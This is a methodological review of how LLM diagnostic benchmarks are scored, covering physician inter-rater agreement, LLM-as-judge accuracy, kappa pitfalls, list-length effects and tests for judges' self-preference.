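Many disagreements concern answers that are less specific than the reference diagnosis. In an example from *MTDiag* (2026), a model answers I21.0, a type of heart attack, when the reference is I21.02, a heart attack from a blockage in one particular artery. An exact comparison of codes marks this wrong, although the model has only left out a detail. Some rubrics treat missing detail differently from extra detail. In *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology diagnosis, a subtype more specific than the reference earns the full two points and a correct but broader category earns one. A physician using a yes-or-no form has to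 mark the broader category either right or wrong.

How much a stricter rule lowers a score depends on how broad the looser rule is. When Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot, their diagnostic system, on 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases, a genetic counselor graded the answers at two levels. CaBot got the broad disease category right in 50 cases (69.4%) and the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 (63.9%). The gap is less than six points, whereas grading by ICD-10 chapter instead of category raised GPT-4's score by about 40. The counselor's "broad category" was evidently much narrower than an ICD-10 chapter.

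A diagnosis can also lack detail because it omits the cause. Nori and colleagues argue that one physician could call a condition "bacterial endocarditis" and another could call it "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*", yet both would treat it the same way. This seems debatable, because doctors choose antibiotics partly by the organism, and an infectious disease specialist might not accept the shorter answer. Still, omitting the organism is a smaller error than naming the wrong one. "Bacterial myocarditis" would have kept *Listeria* among the possibilities, while "Lyme carditis" implies a different bacterium.

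Some reference diagnoses have several parts. An answer that names the main disease but omits a secondary component scores 4 on the SDBench rubric and counts as correct, but a grader that requires the complete diagnosis would reject it. The problem is larger when a patient has several separate illnesses. One patient in the emergency-department data had alcohol withdrawal, pancreatitis, a low platelet count, schizoaffective disorder and HIV. Gaber and colleagues scored such cases in two ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.2% when each of its three predictions counted separately and 82.0% when one correct prediction was enough for the whole patient.

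Verdicts can also differ when a single entry names several conditions. Suppose a model had written "infectious myocarditis (viral, Lyme or *Listeria*)" as one entry. An LLM judge would probably accept it because it includes *Listeria*. A code-based grader that allows one code per entry would have to drop most of it. Under the SDBench rubric, the extra conditions could lower the score to 3, which is a fail. Physicians could reasonably disagree too, since the entry contains the answer but doesn't commit to it.

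### Why long lists have an advantage

A judge that checks each entry separately has more chances to pass a long list by mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect entries and its errors are independent. For a list of n wrong entries, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The judge's chance of passing a useless list works out to 1% for one entry, 3.0% for three, 5.9% for six and 9.6% for ten, even though it is equally accurate on every entry.

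Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A judge will rarely confuse *Listeria* myocarditis with sarcoidosis, but it could confuse it with another form of myocarditis. If the chance of a false match were 5% for each of the six entries with "myocarditis" in their names and 1% for each of the other four, the list would pass by mistake 29% of the time. But errors on similar entries may occur together, which would lower this figure. A judge that misapplies the rule might accept all six entries, and those six errors would wrongly pass only one list.

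The study of AMIE by McDuff and colleagues allows a rough check of the effect of list length. Med-PaLM 2's figure for AMIE's ten-entry lists was five points above the specialists'. If Med-PaLM 2 wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect entries, false matches among the 46% of lists without the exact diagnosis would add 4.4 points, which is most of that difference. But the same error rate would add almost four points for physicians working alone, whose lists had a median of six entries, and the actual difference was under one point. List length may have contributed to the difference for AMIE, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Med-PaLM 2 may also have accepted near misses more readily on AMIE's lists, or it may have rejected some of the physicians' correct answers.

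Longer lists also produce more matches that are correct by luck. In their 2026 study of LLM judges, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of 50 recent CPC cases. The correct diagnosis was first on its list in 12% of cases, in the top three in 14%, and in the top ten in 42%. A few of these matches may be false, since the judge's decision was borderline in at least one of the successes they print. But others name the exact diagnosis, so even a perfect grader would have passed them. Asking one question about the whole list could reduce false matches, but only a shorter list or a stricter rank limit reduces the reward for guessing.

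## How far do physicians agree with one another?

Researchers who test automated graders treat physicians' scores as correct, but two physicians often score the same list of diagnoses differently, and a second panel of physicians may not reproduce the first panel's results.

### Agreement within a panel

The two scorers in the *JAMA* study by Kanjee and colleagues gave GPT-4's list the same Bond score in 46 of 70 cases (66%, κ = 0.57). The two physicians who graded o1-preview for Brodeur and colleagues gave the same score in 120 of 143 cases (84%, κ = 0.66). The physicians in the study by Hirosawa and colleagues agreed on 88.8% of lists (κ = 0.75). Buckley and colleagues pooled physicians' scores from seven studies in a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. The scores for its CPC answers were within one point of each other 92% of the time (κ = 0.68).

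These figures are not directly comparable, because they are based on different definitions of agreement. The last two rows of the table show how much the definition matters, since both describe the same two physicians grading differentials for emergency-room patients.

| Answers graded | Scale | What counts as agreement | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 70 CPC cases | Bond | Same score | 66% | 0.57 |
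| o1-preview, 143 CPC cases | Bond | Same score | 84% | 0.66 |
| Lists for published case reports | Yes or no | Same verdict | 88.8% | 0.75 |
| 481 pooled CPC answers | Bond | Within one point | 92% | 0.68 |
| 911 emergency-room lists | Bond | Same score | 54% | 0.51 |
| 719 emergency-room lists | Bond | Within one point | 88% | 0.66 |

The 54% comes from the final version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, and the 88% from the part of the same data that Buckley and colleagues used for testing. Counting near matches adds 34 points and hides the disagreements that matter most for accuracy. A 4 and a 5 are within one point of each other, but only a 5 means the list contains the diagnosis. Two physicians could therefore agree on every answer by this measure and still report quite different accuracy figures.

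The studies also calculated kappa differently. Brodeur and colleagues used linear weights for the CPC cases, so a gap of two points counts twice as much as a gap of one. Buckley and colleagues used quadratic weights, so it counts four times as much. Kanjee and colleagues don't specify, but their κ was probably weighted too. The final score was 5 for 64% of GPT-4's lists. If each scorer gave 5s about that often, they would agree by chance on at least 41% of lists, and an unweighted κ could not exceed about 0.42.

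Agreement also depends on the answers being graded. A list that plainly contains the diagnosis is easy to grade, and o1-preview produced more such lists than GPT-4. This could explain much of the rise in agreement from 66% to 84% without any change in the physicians' care or skill.

Kappa also drops when nearly all the answers are good, as they were for o1-preview's test plans. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians grade the same model's answers to six diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric. The median score was 97%, and κ was only 0.42. In GRAND-ROUNDS, κ for the same rubric is 0.92 over 115 answers, which vary much more in quality. The quadratic weights probably also account for some of the difference.

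### What reconciliation hides

The published accuracy figures for GPT-4 and o1-preview use the reconciled scores, so a reader can't tell which ones were in dispute.

For GPT-4, the scorers disagreed on 24 of the 70 lists. Kanjee and colleagues don't report how many of these disagreements were between a 5 and a lower score. If half were, 12 lists would have a 5 from only one scorer, and GPT-4's accuracy would change by 17 percentage points depending on whether a list needed one 5 or two to count as correct. The usual confidence intervals don't account for disagreement between scorers. Brodeur and colleagues give a range of 70.7% to 84.8% around o1-preview's 78.3%, but that range treats every final score as certain and reflects only the chance involved in sampling cases.

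Reconciliation probably improves the scores, since a second look can catch a simple mistake such as an overlooked entry. But it can't show whether another team would have settled the same disputes in the same way. Kanjee and Rodman, who graded o1-preview's lists, had also both worked on the earlier GPT-4 study, where Kanjee scored the lists and Rodman resolved disagreements. Colleagues who have graded together are likely to share habits, so two strangers might well agree less.

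### A second panel grades the same answers

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested physician agreement with two separate panels, using patient records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each of 300 patients, two senior specialists in internal medicine or pediatrics read the record separately, then met to agree on the diagnoses, a differential and the reasoning behind them. Their consensus became the reference diagnosis.

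The same two specialists then scored one language model's answer for that patient. They rated it from 1 to 5 on each of the diagnosis, the differential, the clinical reasoning and the safety of treating the patient based on it. Across the study, the panels scored 300 answers from 23 models, plus 30 diagnoses by the hospital's ward doctors.

A second panel re-scored 30 of the model answers, chosen at random. An "LLM jury" also scored the first panels' sample. It consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and its score was the average of theirs. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, describe the comparison in detail. Neither the second panel nor the jury saw the patient's record. They worked from the model's answer and the first panel's diagnoses and reasoning. (Bassett and colleagues write that the jury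 did not see the panel's reasoning, so the two accounts conflict on this point.)

On each of the four scores, the two human panels agreed exactly only 30% to 37% of the time. The table shows how well the second panel and the jury each agreed with the first panel, measured by quadratically weighted κ and Spearman's ρ. Spearman's ρ measures how similarly two graders rank the answers, even if one is consistently stricter.

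| Score | Second panel's κ (30 answers) | Jury's κ (about 330 answers) | Jury's lead in κ, same 30 answers | Jury's lead in ρ, same 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Differential | 0.15 | 0.22 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.40 | +0.17 | +0.40 |
| Patient safety | 0.32 | 0.33 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

In the first two columns, the jury agrees with the first panel better than the second panel does on all four scores, but the samples are very different in size. The last two columns are a fairer test because they compare the jury and the second panel on the same 30 answers. The jury ranked these answers more like the first panel did, and it had a higher κ on three of the four scores. On the diagnosis score, which is the closest to what a diagnostic benchmark measures, the second panel's κ was slightly higher, by a margin that Rouillard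 and colleagues call negligible.

Thirty answers are too few to measure agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the second panel's κ on diagnosis runs from about 0.09 to 0.66, so the two panels' real agreement could be very poor or fairly good. For the differential, the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.50, which includes agreement worse than chance. The jury's lead is most convincing for clinical reasoning. When Rouillard and colleagues resampled the 30 cases 1,000 times, the jury had the higher ρ for clinical reasoning in 99.7% of the samples, but the higher κ for diagnosis in only 39%.

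The safety results need the same caution. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel considered an answer dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The rate was 16.7% for the second panel and 4.2% for the jury, but the second panel's rate amounts to at most two answers.

The jury was also stricter than the physicians. Its diagnosis scores averaged 0.9 points below the first panel's, while the second panel's averaged 0.4 points below, with an interval that includes zero. This strictness lowers the jury's κ but not its ρ. Rouillard and colleagues corrected for it by fitting a curve that converts the jury's scores to the first panel's scale without reversing their order. After the correction, the jury and the second panel had nearly the same κ for diagnosis, and the jury remained ahead on the differential and reasoning.

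Some of the disagreement between the two panels probably arose because only the first had read the whole record before scoring. Rouillard and colleagues doubt that this had a systematic effect, because the first panel scored each answer against its own written diagnosis. But one of their examples suggests that the missing information can matter. The first panel considered a stroke diagnosis dangerous partly because doctors manage strokes differently in younger patients, and the jury had not been told the patient's age. The second panel had the same limited information as the jury, so this can't explain why the jury did better, but it may have lowered agreement for both.

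Even the reference diagnosis was open to dispute. Bassett and colleagues had their most senior physicians re-diagnose the 20 cases in which the models and the first panels disagreed most. When the jury used the senior physicians' diagnoses as the reference, the first panels averaged 2.57 out of 5, and nine of the ten models in the final comparison scored higher. These were the most contested cases, and the senior physicians could see both the models' and the first panels' diagnoses, so the result is weak evidence about the other 280. But it shows that a model can lose points because the reference diagnosis is wrong. This is less likely with CPC cases, where pathology usually settles the answer.

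### One specialist per case, different physicians per model

Some studies have only one physician grade each case, so their results can't be used to measure agreement between graders. In Google's study of AMIE, for example, the same specialist graded all five lists for a case, so a lenient specialist would have raised the scores of both the model and the physicians. The comparison between them is therefore fairly reliable, but the share of AMIE's lists that got the top score (54%) depends on how strict those specialists were.

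One physician's verdict can differ noticeably from a larger group's. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), physicians checked whether particular facts appeared in summaries of patients' records, which should be easier than judging whether two diagnoses match. A single physician agreed with the majority of seven at κ = 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83).

The problem is bigger when different physicians grade different models, because a difference in strictness then looks like a difference in accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on the 70 shared cases, taking GPT-4's scores from the *JAMA* study. If scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, o1-preview was right in 62 cases and GPT-4 in 51. The two panels overlapped, which reduces this problem, and o1-preview is probably the better model. But the lead is 11 cases, and the physicians had initially disagreed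 on 24 of GPT-4's lists, so a modest shift in standards could have noticeably changed the size of the lead.

The emergency-room part of the same study avoids this problem. The same two physicians graded every list, whether it came from a model or a doctor, after software had put the lists into a common format to disguise their source. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, although the first one's few guesses seem to have been nearly all correct. They gave the same score only 54% of the time, but their comparison of models and doctors is still fairer than one between scores from separate panels. Inconsistent grading makes a real difference harder to detect, but it doesn't favor models or doctors unless the graders treat them differently.

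### Is disagreement with physicians an error?

Buckley and colleagues, a group that includes Rodman, Zwaan and Manrai, cite *When it comes to benchmarks, humans are the only way* (Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai, *NEJM AI*, 2025) for the "face validity" of physician grading, which compares models with a real-world standard. They cite *Medical AI has a measurement problem* (Manrai, *Nature*, 2026) for the limitations of that approach. They ask whether graders should be average physicians or experts, generalists or subspecialists, and whether a panel from another region or a community hospital would give different results. They warn that such questions could become a "reproducibility crisis".

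The two positions are compatible, which may be why Manrai is an author of both essays. Physicians can be the right people to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis, even if any two of them are an unreliable sample of the profession. In practice, the sample is very small. In GRAND-ROUNDS, 11 physicians produced all 9,217 scores.

An automated grader that disagrees with one panel is therefore not necessarily wrong. Suppose that every list has one right verdict, yes or no, and that two physicians each reach it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

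agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The 88.8% agreement among Hirosawa's physicians would then mean that p is about 0.94. A perfect grader would disagree with each physician on about 6% of lists, and each disagreement would look like the grader's mistake. The grader would still agree with each physician more often (94%) than the physicians agree with each other, although Buckley and colleagues describe agreement between physicians as an upper bound on a judge's agreement with them. This example is simpler than real cases, where physicians can make the same mistake and a near miss such as Lyme carditis may have no single right verdict.

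Grader error still causes some disagreements, and an agreement figure doesn't show which ones. In the Johannesburg stroke case, the panel had good reason to consider a fact that the jury lacked. In another case, the first panel misread an answer and gave it a low safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, which was among the answer's diagnoses. Rouillard and colleagues had to go back to the individual cases to tell these disagreements apart.

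## How closely do automated graders agree with physicians and with each other?

Most tests of automated graders measure how often the grader and physicians gave the same verdict, without examining individual disagreements. For yes-or-no verdicts, LLM judges have matched physicians on roughly 80% to 97% of answers. The range is wide partly because some answers are much easier to grade than others.

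### An early test of GPT-4

Hirosawa and colleagues ran one of the first large tests in September and October 2023. GPT-4 graded 1,176 lists written by GPT-4 itself, Bard, and LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta. Two physicians graded the same lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third physician settled their disagreements.

| | GPT-4: included | GPT-4: not included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
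| **Physicians: included** | 636 | 189 | 825 |
| **Physicians: not included** | 21 | 330 | 351 |
| **Total** | 657 | 519 | 1,176 |

GPT-4 and the physicians agreed on 966 lists (82.1%), with κ = 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). The two physicians agreed with each other on 88.8% of lists.

In 189 of the 210 disagreements, the physicians found the diagnosis on the list and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's sensitivity was 77.1% and its specificity was 94.0%. A study that relied on GPT-4's grades would therefore have reported lower accuracy than one that relied on the physicians' grades.

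Hirosawa and colleagues attribute the misses to GPT-4's reliance on word patterns, whereas physicians can draw on medical knowledge. The counts could equally well reflect different matching rules between GPT-4 and the physicians. The physicians accepted a list if it identified the diagnosis "precisely and acceptably", which leaves room for near matches. The study collected only one GPT-4 verdict per list, so it doesn't show how often a second run would have changed the result.

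### Judges built for particular benchmarks

Later studies mostly tested judges for use on a single benchmark. To check SDBench's o3 judge, physicians at Microsoft graded 56 diagnoses by the team's best AI system and 56 by doctors, one of each for every case in the test set. After Nori and colleagues reduced the scores to correct or incorrect, agreement was κ = 0.70 on the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 on the doctors'. The judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians considered the judge too strict.

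The CPC-Bench judge had a much larger test. Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with existing grades from three physicians for 1,467 differentials. Accuracy was 86% and the F1 score was 89%. F1 combines the judge's sensitivity with its precision, which is the share of the lists it accepted that the physicians also accepted:

F1 = 2 × (lists both accepted) ÷ (lists the judge accepted + lists the physicians accepted)

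These two figures give an estimated κ of about 0.7. They don't show whether GPT-4.1 was strict or lenient, because F1 is the same whether the errors are false matches or missed matches.

*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler procedure to test 16 models on 1,933 cases from Eurorad, a European library of radiology case reports. Each model gave three possible diagnoses, and Llama-3-70B, another open model from Meta, graded the response "correct" or "wrong". Three radiologists checked a sample of 140 responses, and its grades matched theirs on 123 (87.8%). Only one radiologist graded each of 120 responses. All three graded the other 20 and agreed every time, but if they usually disagreed on about one response in ten, they would still have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20.

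The highest agreement comes from a study of MIRA, an AI agent that works through emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, gave their LLM judge worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. A board-certified physician graded a sample of 200 diagnoses without knowing whether MIRA or a doctor had made each one, and agreed with the judge on 96.5%. Most disagreements were about specificity, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" counts as pneumonia.

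| Judge | Answers checked | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Hirosawa and colleagues) | 1,176 ten-entry lists | 82.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 (CPC-Bench) | 1,467 lists | 86% | About 0.7, estimated here |
| Llama-3-70B (Eurorad) | 140 three-entry lists | 87.8% | Not given |
| o3 (SDBench) | 112 single diagnoses | 95.5% | 0.70 and 0.87 |
| MIRA's judge | 200 diagnoses | 96.5% | Not given |

The judges in the table had different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. All of MIRA's patients had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. "Appendicitis" is easy to match with "acute appendicitis", and a wrong answer is usually a plainly different disease. CPC cases have rarer reference diagnoses, which often include an organism, an organ and a complication, so an answer can be partly right in more ways. A single final diagnosis is also easier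 to grade than a list of ten.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) also found that automated graders agreed less with physicians on harder tasks. In the studies it covered, agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting information from records, but only from 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Physicians' agreement with one another on the harder tasks was not much higher, at 0.57 to 0.73.

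### Eight judges graded the same answers

These studies each tested one judge on different answers, so they can't show how much the choice of judge matters. GRAND-ROUNDS allows a direct comparison. Buckley and colleagues used it to train and test PrecepTron, a judge fine-tuned on physicians' scores, and also tested eight language models as judges on it without that training. Three were leading commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and five were smaller open models. Each judge received the published rubric for the task and returned a score with a justification.

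The comparison covered five tasks, with answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Two tasks used the Bond score, one for CPC cases and the other for emergency room patients at a Boston hospital. The third used a 19-point rubric that gives points for diagnostic reasoning as well as the final answer, the fourth scored written consultation notes, and the fifth concerned treatment decisions.

The table gives mean scores as a percentage of the maximum for the first four tasks. Buckley and colleagues plot all the means but give numerical values for only some.

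| Task | Physicians | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC cases (Bond score) | 88% | 80% | 77% | 71% |
| Emergency-room cases (Bond score) | 78% | Plotted only | Plotted only | 82% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (19 points) | 74% | 59% | 74% | 57% |
| Consultation notes (10 points) | 86% | Plotted only | 91% | Plotted only |

All three commercial models graded CPC cases more strictly than the physicians did, but none was consistently strict or lenient across the tasks. Claude was the strictest of the three on CPC cases, with scores 17 points below the physicians', and the most lenient on emergency-room cases, with scores four points above theirs. Gemini's scores were 11 points below the physicians' on CPC cases, equal to them on diagnostic reasoning and five points above them on consultation notes. GPT-5 was the most lenient model on CPC cases, but its scores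 on diagnostic reasoning were 15 points below those of both the physicians and Gemini.

Claude's reversal is especially informative because both tasks use the Bond score. A researcher who had measured Claude's strictness on CPC cases and applied the same correction to the emergency-room cases would have made the scores less accurate. Differences between the physicians and between the cases may also have contributed to the reversal. Different physicians graded much of the two sets, and the CPC graders may have been more generous than the emergency-room graders. CPC diagnoses also tend to be more complicated, so a strict grader can mark more details as missing.

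The judges also differed from one another, with mean scores for the same answers up to nine points apart on CPC cases and 17 points apart on diagnostic reasoning. These gaps come from comparing the judges directly, so they don't depend on whether the physicians were right.

The next table shows how often each judge's Bond score was within one point of the physicians', with quadratically weighted κ in parentheses.

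| Grader | CPC cases | Emergency-room cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% (0.65) | 87% (0.72) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% (0.62) | 86% (0.73) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% (0.56) | 91% (0.77) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87% (0.61) | 89% (0.59) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% (0.62) | 90% (0.65) |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% (0.55) | 87% (0.68) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% (0.32) | 75% (0.45) |
| Mistral-3-8B | 53% (0.38) | 75% (0.53) |
| Two physicians | 92% (0.68) | 88% (0.66) |

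None of the eight judges reached the physicians' 92% on CPC cases. Larger models were not always better graders. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, both small enough to run on a single good graphics card, matched GPT-5's 87% and did better than Claude and Gemini. The low figures for Llama and Mistral may partly reflect formatting problems, because Buckley and colleagues substituted the score farthest from the physicians' when a judge failed to return a usable one.

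On emergency-room cases, Claude agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, and all three commercial models had a higher κ. This doesn't prove that the models graded better than a physician would, because the last row compares one physician's score with another's, while the other rows compare a judge's score with the physicians' reconciled score or, if there was none, their average. Reconciling or averaging removes some of each physician's quirks and mistakes, which makes the result easier to match. A fair test would compare both the judge's score and one physician's score with a different physician's score.

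Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. Buckley and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and rounded the result to the nearest valid score. The combined judge was within one point of the physicians on 83% of CPC answers, less often than GPT-5 alone. Averaging can cancel errors only when they go in opposite directions, and all three models were stricter than the physicians. The three-model jury in the study by Bassett and colleagues had the same problem.

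### Agreement within one point can hide a large difference in accuracy

The 87% agreement for GPT-5 on CPC cases and the 86% for GPT-4.1 in CPC-Bench are based on different definitions of agreement. In CPC-Bench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians when both gave the same answer on whether the diagnosis was on the list. GPT-5's Bond score only had to be within one point of the physicians' score, so a 4 counted as agreeing with a 5.

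An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose physicians score 100 lists, giving 60 of them a 5, 20 a 4 and 20 a 0. A judge gives the same scores, except that it lowers half of the 5s to 4s.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Quadratically weighted κ | 0.96 |
| Exact agreement | 70% |
| Accuracy according to the physicians (5s only) | 60% |
| Accuracy according to the judge (5s only) | 30% |

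The judge looks nearly perfect on the first two measures but halves the reported accuracy. Weighted κ doesn't reveal this because it treats a one-point difference as a small error anywhere on the scale.

The rule is stricter at the bottom of the scale. The scale has no 1, so 0 and 2 are adjacent scores, but the rule counts them as a disagreement. The difference doesn't matter for a study that reports accuracy, because both scores are failures.

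The mean scores suggest that the problem is real but don't show how large it is. GPT-5's mean of 80% on CPC cases is 0.4 points below the physicians' mean on the five-point scale. If GPT-5 mostly lowered 5s to 4s, the share of lists counted as correct could fall a great deal while agreement within one point stayed high. That share would change much less if GPT-5 instead gave a few lists very low scores.

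Disagreements between a 5 and a 4 can't fully explain Claude's strictness, since its score differed from the physicians' by more than one point on 26% of CPC answers. To find out how using a judge would change an accuracy figure, researchers need to count how often the judge and the physicians agree on whether a list deserves a 5.

### Why kappa falls when most answers are right

Kappa was low for o1-preview's test plans because nearly all of them were good, and the same effect can be large for diagnoses. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It agrees with the physicians on 90% of answers whatever the mix, but κ changes:

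| Share of answers that are right | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 90% | 56% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 90% | 64% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 90% | 82% | 0.43 |

The effect is symmetrical, so κ also falls when nearly all the answers are wrong.

The mix of right and wrong answers probably explains most of the difference between SDBench's two kappas. Nori and colleagues don't say how the five disagreements were divided, but the published kappas fit only one split, with three among the AI system's diagnoses and two among the doctors'. Agreement would then be 94.6% for the AI system and 96.4% for the doctors, a difference of one diagnosis. The kappas of 0.70 and 0.87 are much further apart because kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Chance agreement was higher for the AI system (82%) than for the doctors (73%) because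 about nine in ten of the AI system's diagnoses were right, compared with fewer than two in ten of the doctors'. These kappas therefore don't show that o3 was much worse at grading AI answers.

It could also explain an odd result in the study by Hirosawa and colleagues. GPT-4's agreement with the physicians was lowest on its own lists:

| Model that wrote the lists | κ between GPT-4 and physicians |
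|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 |
| Bard | 0.67 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.63 |

Hirosawa and colleagues suggest that random variation in GPT-4's output or a change of version may explain the low κ on GPT-4's lists. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 wrote better lists than the other two models. The physicians accepted 70% of lists overall. If they accepted 85% of GPT-4's and 63% of the others', a grader with the sensitivity and specificity measured over the whole study would have κ = 0.47 on GPT-4's lists and 0.67 on the rest. The low κ could therefore arise even if GPT-4 graded every model's lists in the same way.

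Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix in this way, because they are calculated separately for right and wrong answers. They can still change if a new set has more borderline answers.

### Newer judges can still be wrong in either direction

Results are mixed on whether newer models have fewer of these problems. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to check answers to 61 recent cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When one clinician reviewed a sample of its grades, F1 was at least 0.97, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4.1 in CPC-Bench. GPT-5.1 may be the better grader, but the comparison is weak because the answers and the human graders also differed. Because only one clinician reviewed the GPT-5.1 grades, we also don't know how much another clinician would have disagreed.

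*ROUNDS* (2026), a benchmark in which models revise their diagnoses as evidence arrives, found a different kind of error with GPT-5-mini. The benchmark's questions were originally multiple-choice, and when a model answers in free text, the judge picks the original option that means the same thing. The judge isn't told which option is correct, so it can't accept an answer merely because it resembles the reference diagnosis.

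Two resident physicians regraded 70 of the answers, half accepted and half rejected by GPT-5-mini, without seeing its verdicts. GPT-5-mini rarely missed a real match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. By contrast, GPT-4 in 2023 rejected many answers that physicians accepted, but when it accepted a list, physicians agreed 97% of the time (636 of 657).

These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the share of accepted matches that are real depends on how many right answers there are. The *ROUNDS* sample also contained equal numbers of acceptances and rejections by design. Still, the judge is clearly lenient, since nearly a third of the matches it accepted were wrong. This is possibly because a judge with a short list of options tends to pick the closest one, even when the answer means something slightly different.

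A third study shows that a judge can be much less reliable on diagnoses than on other parts of an answer. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, grade long second opinions on cases from the same journal. The judge scored facts, reasoning, treatment and other criteria separately, each from 0 to 3. Six physicians scored a set of answers. The researchers used some of those scores to search for better instructions for each criterion, then tested the judge on other cases.

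The average error on the new cases ranged from 0.33 to 1.67 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The largest error was for the final clinical conclusion, which includes agreement with the reference diagnosis, and the search for better instructions did not reduce it. An average error of 1.67 is very poor, since a grader that always answered 1.5 could never be wrong by more than 1.5. The figure may include a penalty for missing scores, and the criterion also covers clarity and the handling of uncertainty, so the diagnosis itself may not be the main difficulty. The average error for the quality of the differential diagnosis was much smaller, at 0.56.

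### Do language models favor their own answers?

A judge often grades answers written by the same model or by another model from the same company. It may show self-preference, which means scoring its own answers higher than they deserve. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported self-preference for general text in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024). It would be a serious problem for a diagnostic benchmark, because the choice of judge would affect which model ranked first.

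A model may score its own answers highly because they are better, so a fair test for self-preference has to compare its scores with those other graders give the same answers, and allow for how strict each grader is in general. Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each answer the same cases, including 143 CPC cases, and then each grade all three sets of answers. They found no systematic self-preference on any of the four tasks they tested. They left out the emergency-room cases because they couldn't send those patients' records to outside companies.

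The other evidence points the same way but is weaker:

- In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini was both a judge and one of the models tested. The physicians agreed with 78.9% of its verdicts on its own answers and 81.0% of its verdicts on other models' answers. The sample had only ten of its own answers, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.
- Ferber and colleagues looked for a preference for AI answers over human ones. They compared the judge with a physician on 37 patients who had one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a doctor, and found no sign that it favored either source. They acknowledge that there were too few disagreements to detect a small bias.
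- GPT-4's low agreement on its own lists in the study by Hirosawa and colleagues is not evidence for or against self-preference. Kappa doesn't show whether GPT-4 was too generous with those lists or too strict.

Some studies used a judge that was also one of the models being graded, without running such a test. In the Eurorad study, Llama-3-70B graded its own answers and came second of 16 models with 73.2%, behind GPT-4o with 79.6%. Self-preference could have inflated its lead of almost ten points over the next model. In *AI Consilium*, GPT-OSS-120B came second of eight for its final conclusions, and Bokov and colleagues warn that self-preference may have affected its scores. But it came only fifth for the clinical opinions it wrote at an earlier stage, so any self-preference was not strong enough to put it near the top at every stage.

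Self-preference seems to be a smaller problem for diagnostic grading than differences in strictness. Buckley and colleagues found gaps of up to 17 points between judges, but no consistent advantage for a judge's own answers. This may be because the judge has a reference diagnosis to compare with the answer. Familiar wording is less likely to sway a judge that is checking whether a list contains sarcoidosis than one that is choosing the better of two essays. Buckley and colleagues tested only three models and didn't examine whether a judge favors other models from the same company.

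A small study of treatment decisions found that two automated judges can rank models differently without either judge favoring itself. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) asked four models to choose devices for 40 invented patients with diseased blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then graded all the answers with the same rubric.

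| Model graded | Score from Claude (of 480) | Score from GPT-4o (of 480) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

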